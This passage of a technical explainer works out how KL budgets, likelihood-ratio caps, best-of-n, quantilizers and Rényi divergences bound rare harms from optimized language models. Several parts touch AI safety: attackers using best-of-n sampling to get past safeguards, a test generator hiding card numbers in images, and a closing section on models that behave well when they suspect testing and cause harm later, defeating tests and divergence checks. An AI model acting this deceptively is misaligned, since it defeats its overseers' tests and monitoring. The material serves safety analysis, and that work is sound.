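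This does not follow. If the safe model divides its probability equally among 200 actions, each has a probability of 0.5 percent, and the permitted set contains 196 of them. When applied to tokens, the rule also allows any dangerous text in which each word is a fairly common choice. Nor does the rule limit how much more likely a permitted action can become, so the powerful model could always take an action that the safe model takes once in a hundred times.

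## Budgets that cap the likelihood ratio instead

The logarithm in the permitted harm comes from KL divergence, not from selection itself. If a developer instead limits the selector to making each reply at most M times as likely as it was under the base assistant, harm also becomes at most M times as likely. The limit on harm is then a million times lower for a base assistant that is a million times safer.

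### Harm in proportion to the base rate

The proof takes one line. If Q(x) ≤ M · P(x) for every reply x, then adding up both sides over the harmful replies gives

Q(E) ≤ M · p.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use this bound to limit copying. Their base model is trained without access to a particular copyrighted work. It would be very unlikely to reproduce a long passage of that work, so a model under a cap would rarely reproduce it either. They state the cap as log M and call it the maximum KL divergence, because it is the largest value of the log likelihood ratio, and KL divergence is the average of that log ratio. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so a cap of M also keeps the KL divergence at or below ln M.

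A cap of 1 nat therefore makes M equal to e, about 2.72. In the running example, this cap permits harm in 2.7 replies per million, or 0.00027 percent, while a KL budget of 1 nat permits 9.5 percent. A selector reaches the limit of 2.7 per million by multiplying the probability of every harmful reply by e and making the harmless ones very slightly less likely. Its KL divergence from the base is about a millionth of a nat.

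The cap also limits the expected damage, because the average of any nonnegative quantity can grow at most M-fold. In the earlier example with three kinds of harm, a KL budget of 1 nat let the rarest kind reach 43,000 expected victims per reply. Under a cap of e, no kind can exceed 2.7 expected victims per million replies.

Vyas and colleagues prove that a KL budget gives a similar guarantee if the log likelihood ratio is nearly always close to its average. If it differs from its average by more than a fraction ε with probability at most δ, then

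Q(E) ≤ e^((1 + ε)D) · p + δ.

The worst-case distribution for 1 nat is far from meeting this condition. Its log likelihood ratio is −0.1 for harmless replies and 11.46 for harmful ones, so it is never near the average of 1. If ε covers the harmless replies but not the harmful ones, δ is 9.5 percent, which is the full probability of harm that the budget permits.

### Keeping the best of n drafts

Some common selection methods cap the likelihood ratio automatically. In best-of-n sampling, the base model writes n independent drafts and a scoring model picks the best. The chosen reply can be harmful only if at least one draft is, so if each draft is harmful with probability p, the probability of harm is at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most n · p.

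The same factor limits every single reply. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution when no two replies have the same score. Let F be the base probability of drawing a reply that scores no higher than x, and let F⁻ be the probability of drawing one that scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns x if all n drafts score no higher than x and at least one of them is x, which has probability

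F^n − (F⁻)^n.

Since F − F⁻ is P(x), and neither number exceeds 1, the difference is at most n · P(x).

The KL divergence grows much more slowly than n. Rank the base's replies by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a random draft has a rank u spread evenly over the scale. The best of n drafts has density n · u^(n−1), which is also the likelihood ratio. Under that density ln u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is

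ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers often quoted as exact, is only an upper bound. If the base has two equally likely replies, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as the model writes more drafts. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely reply, so the formula is accurate when every complete reply is very unlikely.

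If a selector picks one reply from 1,000 drafts and the base harm rate is one in a million, the probability of harm is at most 0.1 percent. The KL divergence can be as high as 5.9 nats, and a bound based on that figure alone would allow harm in up to 48 percent of replies.

Smaller numbers of drafts, n, still give much of the benefit. If rewards under the base follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of ten drafts scores 1.54σ above average. No selector with the same KL divergence, 1.40 nats, could gain more than 1.67σ. If a harmful event has probability one in a million under the base, using ten drafts limits its probability to one in 100,000, while the KL divergence alone guarantees only a limit of 12.9 percent.

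Attackers can also use best-of-n, by requesting many replies and keeping a harmful one. Beirami and colleagues cite two studies that used it to get past models' safeguards. If one reply in a million is harmful, an attacker would need about 693,000 replies for an even chance of getting a harmful one.

### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer ranks the base's outputs by score and samples from the top fraction f in proportion to their base probabilities. Jessica Taylor proposed this design as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action, since that action may score well only because of a mistake in the score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes her work.

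Each output in the top fraction becomes 1/f times as likely, so

Q(E) ≤ p/f.

This is the top-fraction selector from the section on the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. When f is one in a thousand, its KL divergence is 6.9 nats. That divergence alone would allow harm in 55 percent of replies, but the ratio cap limits it to 0.1 percent.

Among all selectors under a cap of M, the quantilizer with f = 1/M has the highest average score. A selector maximizes its average score by raising the probability of the best-scoring output to the cap, then doing the same with the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The outputs that receive probability are then exactly the top 1/M.

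With normally distributed rewards, a cap of e on the likelihood ratio allows usefulness to rise by up to 1.02σ, compared with 1.41σ for a KL budget of 1 nat. The cap reduces the possible gain by about a quarter and the permitted probability of harm by a factor of 35,000. A cap of 10 is better than the KL budget on both measures, since it allows a gain of up to 1.75σ and limits harm to one reply in 100,000.

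*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. If the score omits costs that average at most k under the base, those costs average at most k/f under the quantilizer. No other strategy has a better guarantee if the omitted costs can be arbitrarily large and there are no omitted benefits. The assumption about benefits matters because a huge omitted benefit could offset an equally huge cost in the base's average, and a quantilizer might keep the cost and lose the benefit. If both can be unlimited, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee. If the omitted costs have a known maximum but the benefits are unlimited, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

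Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Only the strictest quantilizer on the hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation of the human demonstrations. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on limited data (the top 1 percent of the 3,835 hopping records is 38 attempts), so they only approximated the distribution in the theorems.

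MIRI's summary warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that likelihood ratios multiply across decisions. If an agent makes six decisions and draws each from the top tenth, a sequence of six actions can become a million times as likely as it was under the base. A plan that the base would carry out once in a million times could become certain, even though each decision stayed within the cap of 10.

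### Between KL and a ratio cap

KL divergence and the ratio cap are two members of one family, the Rényi divergences. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(Q‖P) = ln( Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x))^α ) / (α − 1).

Raising the ratio to a higher power gives more weight to the replies whose probability has grown most. The divergence approaches KL(Q‖P) as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. The divergence never decreases as α rises, so a budget of 1 nat becomes stricter.

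To bound the probability of harm, keep only the harmful replies in the sum. Their likelihood ratios average q/p when weighted by their base probabilities. The power function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the ratios' α-th powers is at least (q/p)^α. Hence

p · (q/p)^α ≤ e^((α − 1) · D_α), which means q ≤ (p · e^(D_α))^((α − 1)/α).

Under a Rényi divergence budget, the maximum probability of the harmful event falls as a power of its base rate, rather than logarithmically as it does under a KL budget. The exponent is 1/2 for order 2 and 9/10 for order 10.

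Order 2 is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)² over replies drawn from the base and equals e^(D_2) − 1. It has its own short derivation. Define a variable that is 1 for harmful replies and 0 for harmless ones. The increase q − p is the covariance, under the base, between this variable and the likelihood ratio. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which are √(p(1 − p)) and √χ². Therefore

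q ≤ p + √( p(1 − p) · χ² ).

The two-factor selector from the derivation of the exact KL bound reaches this limit. When D_2 is 1 nat, χ² is 1.72, and the permitted probability of harm in the running example is 0.13 percent. The general Rényi formula gives a slightly higher 0.16 percent because its derivation leaves out the harmless replies.

The next table gives exact limits for a budget of 1 nat and a base harm rate of one in a million. The last column shows how many times lower each limit is at a base rate of one in a trillion.

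| Divergence limited to 1 nat | Permitted harm | Reduction for a base a million times safer |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 9.5% | 2.2 times |
| Rényi, order 1.1 | 5.6% | 4.8 times |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.13% | 1,000 times |
| Rényi, order 10 | 0.00098% | 250,000 times |
| Ratio cap | 0.00027% | 1,000,000 times |

For orders close to 1, the simple formula is a poor approximation of the exact limit. At order 1.1 it gives 31 percent, which is worse than the KL bound.

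Mroueh and Nitsure calculate how far best-of-n can move from the base under many of these measures, so we can test each measure on the case of 1,000 drafts, where the true limit is 0.1 percent.

| What is known about the selector | Its value for 1,000 drafts | Harm that must be allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.992 | 99.2% |
| KL divergence | 5.91 nats | 48% |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 6.22 nats | 2.2% |
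| Rényi divergence, order 10 | 6.65 nats | 0.16% |
| Largest likelihood ratio | 1,000 | 0.1% |

### Why specialists in rare events changed divergence

Mathematicians who study rare failures had already replaced KL divergence, which they usually call relative entropy, for a related reason. In *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) studied how wrong a calculated failure probability could be if its model was slightly wrong. One of their examples is a queue that overflows. In such systems, the probability of failure typically shrinks exponentially as some quantity n grows, such as the number of time steps or independent components. An engineer needs to know whether the probability still does so under the true distribution.

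A bound based on KL divergence can stay constant as the number of measurements grows, even when the failure becomes exponentially less likely under the model. Suppose a model treats n measurement errors as independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gives some failure a probability of e^(−n/2). If the true mean is 0.1, each measurement adds 0.005 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 0.005n. A budget of that size allows a failure probability of roughly 0.005n/0.5n, or about 1 percent, however large n becomes. The failure bound of Makarychev and colleagues similarly stopped shrinking for larger networks.

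The Rényi divergence for the same error is α times as large, 0.005αn. At order 10, the bound on the probability of failure is

( e^(−0.5n) · e^(0.05n) )^0.9 = e^(−0.405n).

For 100 measurements, the model gives the failure a probability of about 2 in 10²², and the Rényi bound limits the true probability to about 3 in 10¹⁸. The KL bound is still about 1 percent. Atar and colleagues prove the general inequality for every order above 1, so an engineer can try several orders and use the lowest bound. The inequality also holds when the true errors are not independent.

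Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, extended the method to small changes in a model's parameters. They study the proportional change in a rare event's probability p when a parameter moves slightly. The classical bound on this change, of the Cramér–Rao type, grows like 1/√p, so it becomes looser as the event becomes rarer. It is the small-change version of the chi-squared bound, which has the same fault. In the running example, a chi-squared budget of 1.72 allows a one-in-a-million harm to become 1,300 times as likely.

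The replacement bound uses the full distribution of the score function, rather than only its variance as the Cramér–Rao bound does. The score function measures how quickly each outcome's log probability changes with the parameter. For 100 of the measurements above and an event with probability e^(−50), the new bound limits the rate of change of the event's log probability to 100, compared with 700 billion under the Cramér–Rao bound. With a limit of 100, shifting the mean by 0.01 multiplies the event's probability by at most about e. A single calculation of the new bound covers all events of a given rarity, whereas simulation would require a separate calculation for each event.

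### Total variation, a weaker budget than KL

Capping the total variation distance is no improvement on capping KL divergence. If the base has probability p of harm, a cap of t allows a probability of up to p + t. Making the base safer hardly lowers this bound, because it stays at least t however small p is.

As the first section mentioned, Cohen and colleagues proved that under such a budget, the only actions that become more likely are those that score highest on a flawed objective. If the optimizer had raised the probability of any other action, it could move that extra probability to the best action and increase its reward without increasing the distance from the base.

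An optimizer would therefore move its whole allowance from low-scoring replies to the single reply that most exploits the scoring error. Under a KL budget, each further increase in one reply's ratio uses more of the budget than the last, so the optimizer does better by also making many fairly good replies more likely. A ratio cap of M forces it to spread its probability over replies that together have at least 1/M of the probability under the base distribution.

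### What a ratio cap costs

A developer can calculate the likelihood ratio of one reply by multiplying its token probabilities under each model and dividing one product by the other. Finding the largest ratio among all possible replies is harder, because a language model can write far more replies than anyone could check. Sampling helps only with replies that the selected model gives fairly often. If selection raises the probability of a harmful reply from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, its ratio is ten million, but a test of 10,000 replies would miss it about nine times out of ten.

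The largest ratio can also be infinite when two distributions are almost the same. In the measurement example, the distributions with means 0 and 0.1 have a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, but the ratio between them grows without limit as the error grows. No finite cap on the ratio would allow this change, although the Rényi divergence is finite at every order. Long texts have a milder form of the problem, since a reply of 1,000 tokens may become about 21,000 times as likely if each token may become 1 percent more likely.

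A cap also limits good replies. Suppose the base solves a difficult problem once in 10,000 attempts. With a cap of e, the success rate can be at most 0.027 percent, and a selector needs a cap of 9,000 to succeed 90 percent of the time. That cap would let the probability of a one-in-a-million harm rise to 0.9 percent. Allowing the same success rate with a KL budget would take 7.96 nats, which would let the probability of harm rise to 62 percent. A cap strict enough to keep harm extremely rare can therefore make a system useless for hard tasks. But when useful replies are more common than harmful ones, a cap loose enough to allow the useful ones can still protect better than the corresponding KL budget.

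*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses limiting how strongly agents optimize, citing Taylor's work. It predicts that this would significantly reduce performance, because the limit affects all of an agent's planning, and does not expect the approach to be worthwhile.

A cap protects only against events that are rare under the base model on the same prompt. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes a copyrighted text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. Even a model that was never trained on the work would print it, so the cap has no effect. They regard this as reasonable, since a word processor would do the same. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) is more critical and proves that a model can satisfy the cap and still enable users to copy a work word for word.

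### Enforcing a cap while the system runs

The difficulty of checking every reply disappears if the system tests each one before sending it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, do this with a safe policy P and an optimized policy whose safety is unknown. Call the optimized policy's distribution O. They choose a threshold β and define the selected distribution as

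Q(x) = min( O(x), β · P(x) ) / ψ,

where ψ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The system can sample from Q without calculating ψ. It can draw a reply x from the optimized policy and accept it with probability β · P(x)/O(x), or with certainty if this value is more than 1. If it rejects the reply, it draws again. For small values of β, drawing from the safe policy and adjusting the acceptance rule is more efficient.

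The rescaling raises the true cap from β to β/ψ. In the example of the assistant with three possible replies, if the selected distribution is the optimized policy and β is 1, the smaller of the two probabilities is 0.25 for every reply. These add up to 0.75, so rescaling gives each reply a probability of one third. The long answer had a probability of 0.25 under the base, so it has become 1.33 times as likely.

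The user chooses a tolerated rate of harm, and the method finds a suitable β from records of what the safe policy did and which of its actions caused harm. It reweights each record by how much more or less likely the action would be under the new policy, and adds a pessimistic allowance for the next, unseen action. Starting from the smallest β, it raises β until the estimated rate of harm would exceed the tolerance. The researchers prove that the true average rate then exceeds the tolerance by at most an amount that depends on how much β would change if one record were replaced. The proof assumes that the safe policy is within the tolerance and that the mix of situations stays the same. It also uses exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

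In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on protein design, where many sequences break a feasibility rule. Without a cap, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon broke the rule. The method kept the share of violations near the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60 percent gave slightly better results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

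These tolerances are far above one in a million, a rate the calibration could not easily reach. With n records, the pessimistic allowance for the next action is at least 1/(n + 1) of the maximum loss, so certifying a rate of one in a million takes about a million records even if none contains harm. A developer who already has a reliable estimate of p can skip the calibration and use the bound β · p/ψ directly.

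The method of He and colleagues instead limits the KL divergence at each token. With a limit of 0.001 nats, a token's probability could still rise from one in a million under the safe model to 0.023 percent. Capping the log likelihood ratio at 0.001 nats would let it rise by only a tenth of a percent of its original value.

The consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues, described earlier, in effect caps the ratio at R relative to the average of the safe models, without needing a single trusted base. They tested it on hidden messages, which no inspection of the output can reliably reveal. Two copies of an image generator worked normally, and a third hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. Choosing a generator at random would leak the number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It returned no picture for 37 percent of the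 prompts with R at 1, and always returned one with R at 4. The test was easy because the third generator assigned its own pictures a probability of 1 and all others zero.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to record the acceptance probabilities after each failed attempt and use them to identify models that seem unsafe for the task. The algorithm then excludes those models from the group's decision. The paper proves that the risk of the modified algorithm stays below a threshold that the operator can control.

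## Choosing and checking a budget for a language model

Developers who know how much harm they can tolerate can run the exact bound backwards to find the largest safe budget. If b is the tolerated probability of harm and p the base harm rate, that budget is

D = kl(b‖p).

When b is 1 percent and p is one in a million, the budget is 0.082 nats, as calculated earlier. The table also gives the budgets in nats for other cases.

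| Tolerated harm | Base rate 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.06 | 1.75 | 2.44 |
| 1% | 0.082 | 0.151 | 0.220 |
| 0.1% | 0.0059 | 0.0128 | 0.0197 |
| 0.01% | 0.00036 | 0.00105 | 0.0017 |

Lowering the target probability tenfold divides the budget by between 11 and 16, while the budget grows by a factor of slightly less than 3 at most if the base model is a thousand times less likely to produce the harmful event.

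If the budget is fixed instead, the same equation gives the base rate that the target requires. For rare harms it is very nearly

p = e^( −(D + h(b))/b ),

where h is the binary entropy. With a budget of 1 nat and a target of 1 percent, the exponent is −105.6, which gives the rate of about one in 10⁴⁶ mentioned earlier. Each further nat divides the required base rate by e^(1/b), which is about 10⁴³ for this target.

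### The same target under other measures

In *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia compared the required base rate, which Jiang and Guan called the perturbed risk level, across several measures of divergence. They assumed that an uncertain disturbance could follow any of 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each measure, they searched for the normal base distribution that covered all 25 with the smallest budget. They then calculated the perturbed risk level for a target of 1 percent, a typical value in control engineering.

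Each measure has its own base distribution, so the levels are not directly comparable. The last column of the table therefore expresses the levels as a design requirement for a machine that fails whenever the disturbance exceeds some limit.

| Measure | Budget needed to cover all 25 | Required base risk | Disturbance the machine must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio cap | 2.05 | 0.0049 | 5.4 |
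| Chi-squared divergence | 0.36 | 0.0003 | 6.1 |
| KL divergence | 0.19 | 0 (rounded) | 10.5 |
| Total variation distance | 0.24 | 0 | No limit is enough |

The KL entry is about 2 in 10¹¹ by the formula above, which rounds to zero. To protect against the same 25 possibilities, an engineer who used KL divergence would have to build a machine nearly twice as strong as the one needed under the ratio cap. Heinlein and colleagues found that the cap allowed the highest base risk for every target below 40 percent.

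The cap has this advantage only because the engineer can choose the base. The cap is finite only if the base distribution's tails are at least as wide as those of every distribution it must cover, so the search selected a base with a standard deviation of 2.03. A developer who uses an existing language model as the base usually cannot change its tails.

### What the penalty weight reveals about D

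To apply the bound to a trained model, a developer needs the model's KL divergence from the base model over whole outputs. The weight of the KL penalty used in training is a poor substitute. With a yes/no reward and a penalty weight of β, the only guarantee is that ideal training makes each output at most e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base model. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applies this limit to text-to-image models. If the reward favoured harm and the base rate were one in a million, β would have to be about 0.108 to keep harm at 1 percent.

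Developers often use much smaller weights. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.001 when training language models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with right-or-wrong rewards. That weight guarantees only that the likelihood ratio is at most e^1000. Training normally stops well short of the ideal distribution, so the actual divergence may be modest, but the penalty does not guarantee that it will be.

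Other developers have dropped the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers from 2025 that report better performance without it. Developers who keep a penalty may measure divergence from a model other than the base. In one set of experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* penalized divergence from a recent copy of the model being trained. This penalty helped stability, since without it errors increased over training when rewards were rare. However, it does not limit how far the model moves from the base in total.

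A penalty can also fail because of a programming mistake. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* describes an incorrect implementation that does not restrain the divergence at all. In trials with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this version produced the most divergence for a given reward, whatever the penalty weight. A developer therefore has to measure D after training, even if the training included a penalty.

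### Measured divergences

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. They report in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that its divergence from the original model, totalled over a whole review, averaged 6.76 nats.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, to correct or withdraw its own false statements. On tokens that name facts, the trained model's divergence from the original averaged 0.015 nats per token for correct facts and 0.019 for incorrect ones. The average answer in the project's data contained about 42 correct and 15 incorrect facts. If each fact takes up at least one token, these tokens alone add about 0.9 nats or more to the divergence of an answer.

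In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B on mathematics without a KL penalty. The per-token divergence peaked within the first two tokens and was small afterwards. The change in the probability of a particular opening gives a lower bound on the divergence of the whole answer, by the data-processing inequality. Training raised the chance that Olmo would begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" from 14 to 65 percent, so its divergence per answer is at least kl(0.65‖0.14), or 0.68 nats. The chance that Qwen would begin with "Alright," rose from 4 to 58 percent, so its divergence is at least 1.20 nats.

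The last column of the table applies the exact bound to these figures, for a harm with a base rate of one in a million.

| Model | Basis of the figure | KL per output (nats) | Permitted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Measured over whole outputs | 6.76 | 54% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | Estimated from tokens that name facts | At least about 0.9 | At least 8.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Calculated from the first two tokens | At least 0.68 | At least 6.7% |
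| Qwen3-14B | Calculated from the first two tokens | At least 1.20 | At least 11.3% |

All four are well above the 0.082 nats that would keep the probability of such a harm to at most 1 percent. Their divergence is too large to prove that the models are safe, though this does not mean that they are dangerous.

The results for Olmo also show how much a few tokens can change. The original model solved 41.7 percent of the problems on its own and 77.7 percent when it continued an opening written by the trained model, which solved 75.1 percent itself. Openings also affect safety. Wang and colleagues found that starting with "Okay," made the original Olmo refuse less often and give more harmful answers to unsafe requests, but putting a blank line before the word made its refusals more selective.

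Anyone measuring D also has to decide which distributions to compare. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens and discard the rest. If the base model discards a token that the new model keeps, the KL divergence is infinite. *Sparse but Critical* used the Jensen–Shannon divergence partly to avoid this problem, but the exact bound does not apply to that measure. A developer can instead compare the distribution the new model actually samples from with the base model's full distribution, provided that p is the harm rate under that full distribution.

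### Estimating the base harm rate

If n independent outputs from the base model contain no harm, then p, the base model's probability of producing a harmful output, is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Confirming that p is below one in a million therefore takes about three million outputs, all harmless, and confirming that it is below one in a trillion would take about three trillion.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate rates too small to measure by sampling. The method starts with a detector that recognizes catastrophic actions. If the detector is also a neural network, it and the model form one larger network, whose final output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The method then models the distribution of the larger network's activations (its internal values) layer by layer, rather than searching for an input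 that produces a 1. The modeled distribution at the last layer gives an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

Suppose the detector flags an action only if each of 20 internal quantities is too large. If each is too large in 1 percent of cases, independently of the others, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No one would observe such an event by sampling, but measuring each of the 20 quantities separately is easy.

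The simplest version of the method treats the activations at each layer as normally distributed and carries their means and covariances forward. Another version models the activations as sums of features that switch on independently, and chooses those features by minimizing a KL divergence. Here the researchers ran into the same weakness that a KL budget has. The divergence is an average over typical behaviour, so rare harm adds little to it, and a feature that signals lethal actions may hardly affect it. The Alignment Research Center considers finding a more sensitive measure one of the main open questions.

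In the experiments the researchers had done by then, these methods had not beaten importance sampling, an older technique that draws inputs from a distribution in which harm is more common, then corrects the result using the likelihood ratio. The researchers also did not know how to build a detector that catches most catastrophes but lets a useful model work.

The exact bound is not very sensitive to errors in p. If a developer sets the budget D at 0.082 nats on the assumption that p is one in a million, and the true rate is ten times higher, the permitted probability of harm rises only from 1 percent to 1.3 percent. If p is correct but D is ten times too large, it rises to 8 percent.

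An estimate of p can be off by far more than a factor of ten if the prompts change. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, the original Qwen3 models that Lee and colleagues tested gave harmful answers 35 to 68 percent of the time, with the largest model at the low end and the smallest at the high end. At a base rate of 35 percent, a budget of 1 nat permits harm up to 99 percent of the time.

A budget measured from such a base also limits how far its harmful answers can be corrected. By the restriction rule, making every answer to these prompts acceptable requires an average divergence of at least 0.43 nats for the largest model and 1.15 nats for the smallest. A limit of 0.082 nats on every prompt would keep both models from becoming harmful on prompts they already answer harmlessly, but it is too small to make them safe on these prompts.

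### How a sampled estimate misses the harm

A language model has too many possible replies to compute the KL divergence exactly, so developers estimate it. They sample replies from the new model and average the logarithms of their likelihood ratios. This estimate can be badly wrong when the new model is more likely to produce the harmful event, which is the change that matters most here.

Suppose the new model has raised the probability of a harm a millionfold, from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the base model. The true divergence is 0.0128 nats. The developer estimates it by sampling replies from the new model and averaging the log of the ratio of the new model's probability to the base model's. Each harmful reply adds 13.8 to the total before averaging, and each harmless one subtracts 0.001. A sample of 1,000 replies has a 37 percent chance of containing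 no harmful reply, in which case the estimate is −0.001 nats and the developer would conclude that nothing had changed.

Even in this idealized case, estimating the divergence to within about 10 percent takes about 116,000 replies. Real models also differ slightly on ordinary replies, which adds noise. Amini and colleagues estimated the divergence for their GPT-2 model by averaging over 512 prompts. The standard deviation was 0.16 nats with one sample per prompt and 0.05 nats with ten. Even 0.05 nats is about four times the divergence in the example.

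A popular alternative adds P(x)/Q(x) − 1 to each logarithm, which keeps the estimate from being negative. In the example, a sample with no harmful reply would then give an estimate of half a millionth of a nat, so the developer would not even have an impossible negative value as a warning. Amini and colleagues found this estimator unstable in practice. It gave 6.28 nats instead of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.79 at ten samples per prompt, because a few reviews that had become very unlikely after training had enormous values of P(x)/Q(x).

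Their own estimator uses more of the information in each sample. At every position in a sampled reply, it calculates the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, and it adds up the results. The estimate cannot be negative, and its standard deviation was 0.03 nats with ten samples per prompt. If the harm in the example always began with a particular first token, a single reply would be enough to measure the full 0.0128 nats, even if the model did not produce the harmful token.

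An estimate of the divergence from sampled replies can miss changes that occur only in rare contexts. Suppose one reply in a thousand, under both models, mentions an obscure topic. After mentioning it, the base model turns harmful once in a million times and the new model always does. The divergence is then 0.0138 nats, all of it from contexts that only one reply in a thousand reaches.

More samples reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the likelihood ratio of an unsampled output can be arbitrarily large. The way to be sure of D is to enforce it as a limit while the system generates text, as Cohen and colleagues and He and colleagues did.

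### Testing the outputs directly

If people can recognize the harm, testing the new model is usually simpler than bounding its divergence. When n independent outputs are all harmless, the probability of harm is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95 percent confidence.

| Harmless outputs in a row | Limit on harm, 95% confidence | KL budget with the same limit, base rate one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 nat |
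| 299 | 1% | 0.082 nats |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.0059 nats |

Thirty harmless outputs thus support the same limit as a budget of 1 nat, and the developer doesn't need to know the base harm rate. The test has a 5 percent chance of missing a higher rate, whereas the KL bound is certain if its two inputs are correct. But a developer who has to estimate the divergence from samples loses that certainty and needs many more samples than the direct test does.

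Testing the base instead of the new model also wastes tests when there is only one new model. After 2,995 harmless outputs from the base, p is at most 0.1 percent, and even a budget of 0.01 nats then allows harm in up to 0.82 percent of the new model's replies. The same number of harmless outputs from the new model would have shown that its rate of harm is at most 0.1 percent.

Testing the base can take fewer outputs overall if a developer makes many versions of it, for instance a separate one for each customer. Three million harmless outputs from the base limit p to about one in a million. Any version held within 0.0059 nats of the base then has at most a 0.1 percent probability of harm, without further tests. Testing a version directly for the same limit takes about 3,000 outputs, so testing the base takes fewer in total once there are more than about a thousand versions.

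A KL budget is most useful when people cannot recognize the harm in a test. For example, an assistant that writes software might leave security flaws that surface only after two years of use. The developers may know how often the old assistant's code led to a break-in, but they can't wait two years to measure the new assistant's rate. If they keep the new assistant within a small KL budget of the old one, and users treat its code in the same way, they can use the old rate and the budget to bound the new rate. Given a rough upper limit on p, the budget also bounds the probability of harms that nobody has thought to test for.

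Direct tests and measured divergences both fail if the model behaves differently in deployment. The Alignment Research Center discusses AI systems that deliberately behave well when they suspect they are in training, in order to cause harm later. Thousands of harmless test outputs would be no evidence about how such a system acts in use, and a divergence estimated from those outputs would not reflect the change. A budget enforced on every reply in deployment would still keep the system close to its base model. But this gives little assurance if the base model has the same hidden aim, because the developers will have estimated its harm rate from tests in which it behaved well.

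The researchers hope that estimates of very small probabilities could expose such a system, because it would occasionally misjudge whether it was being tested. A well-meaning model would almost never take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated, so even a rough estimate might be enough to tell the two kinds of model apart.
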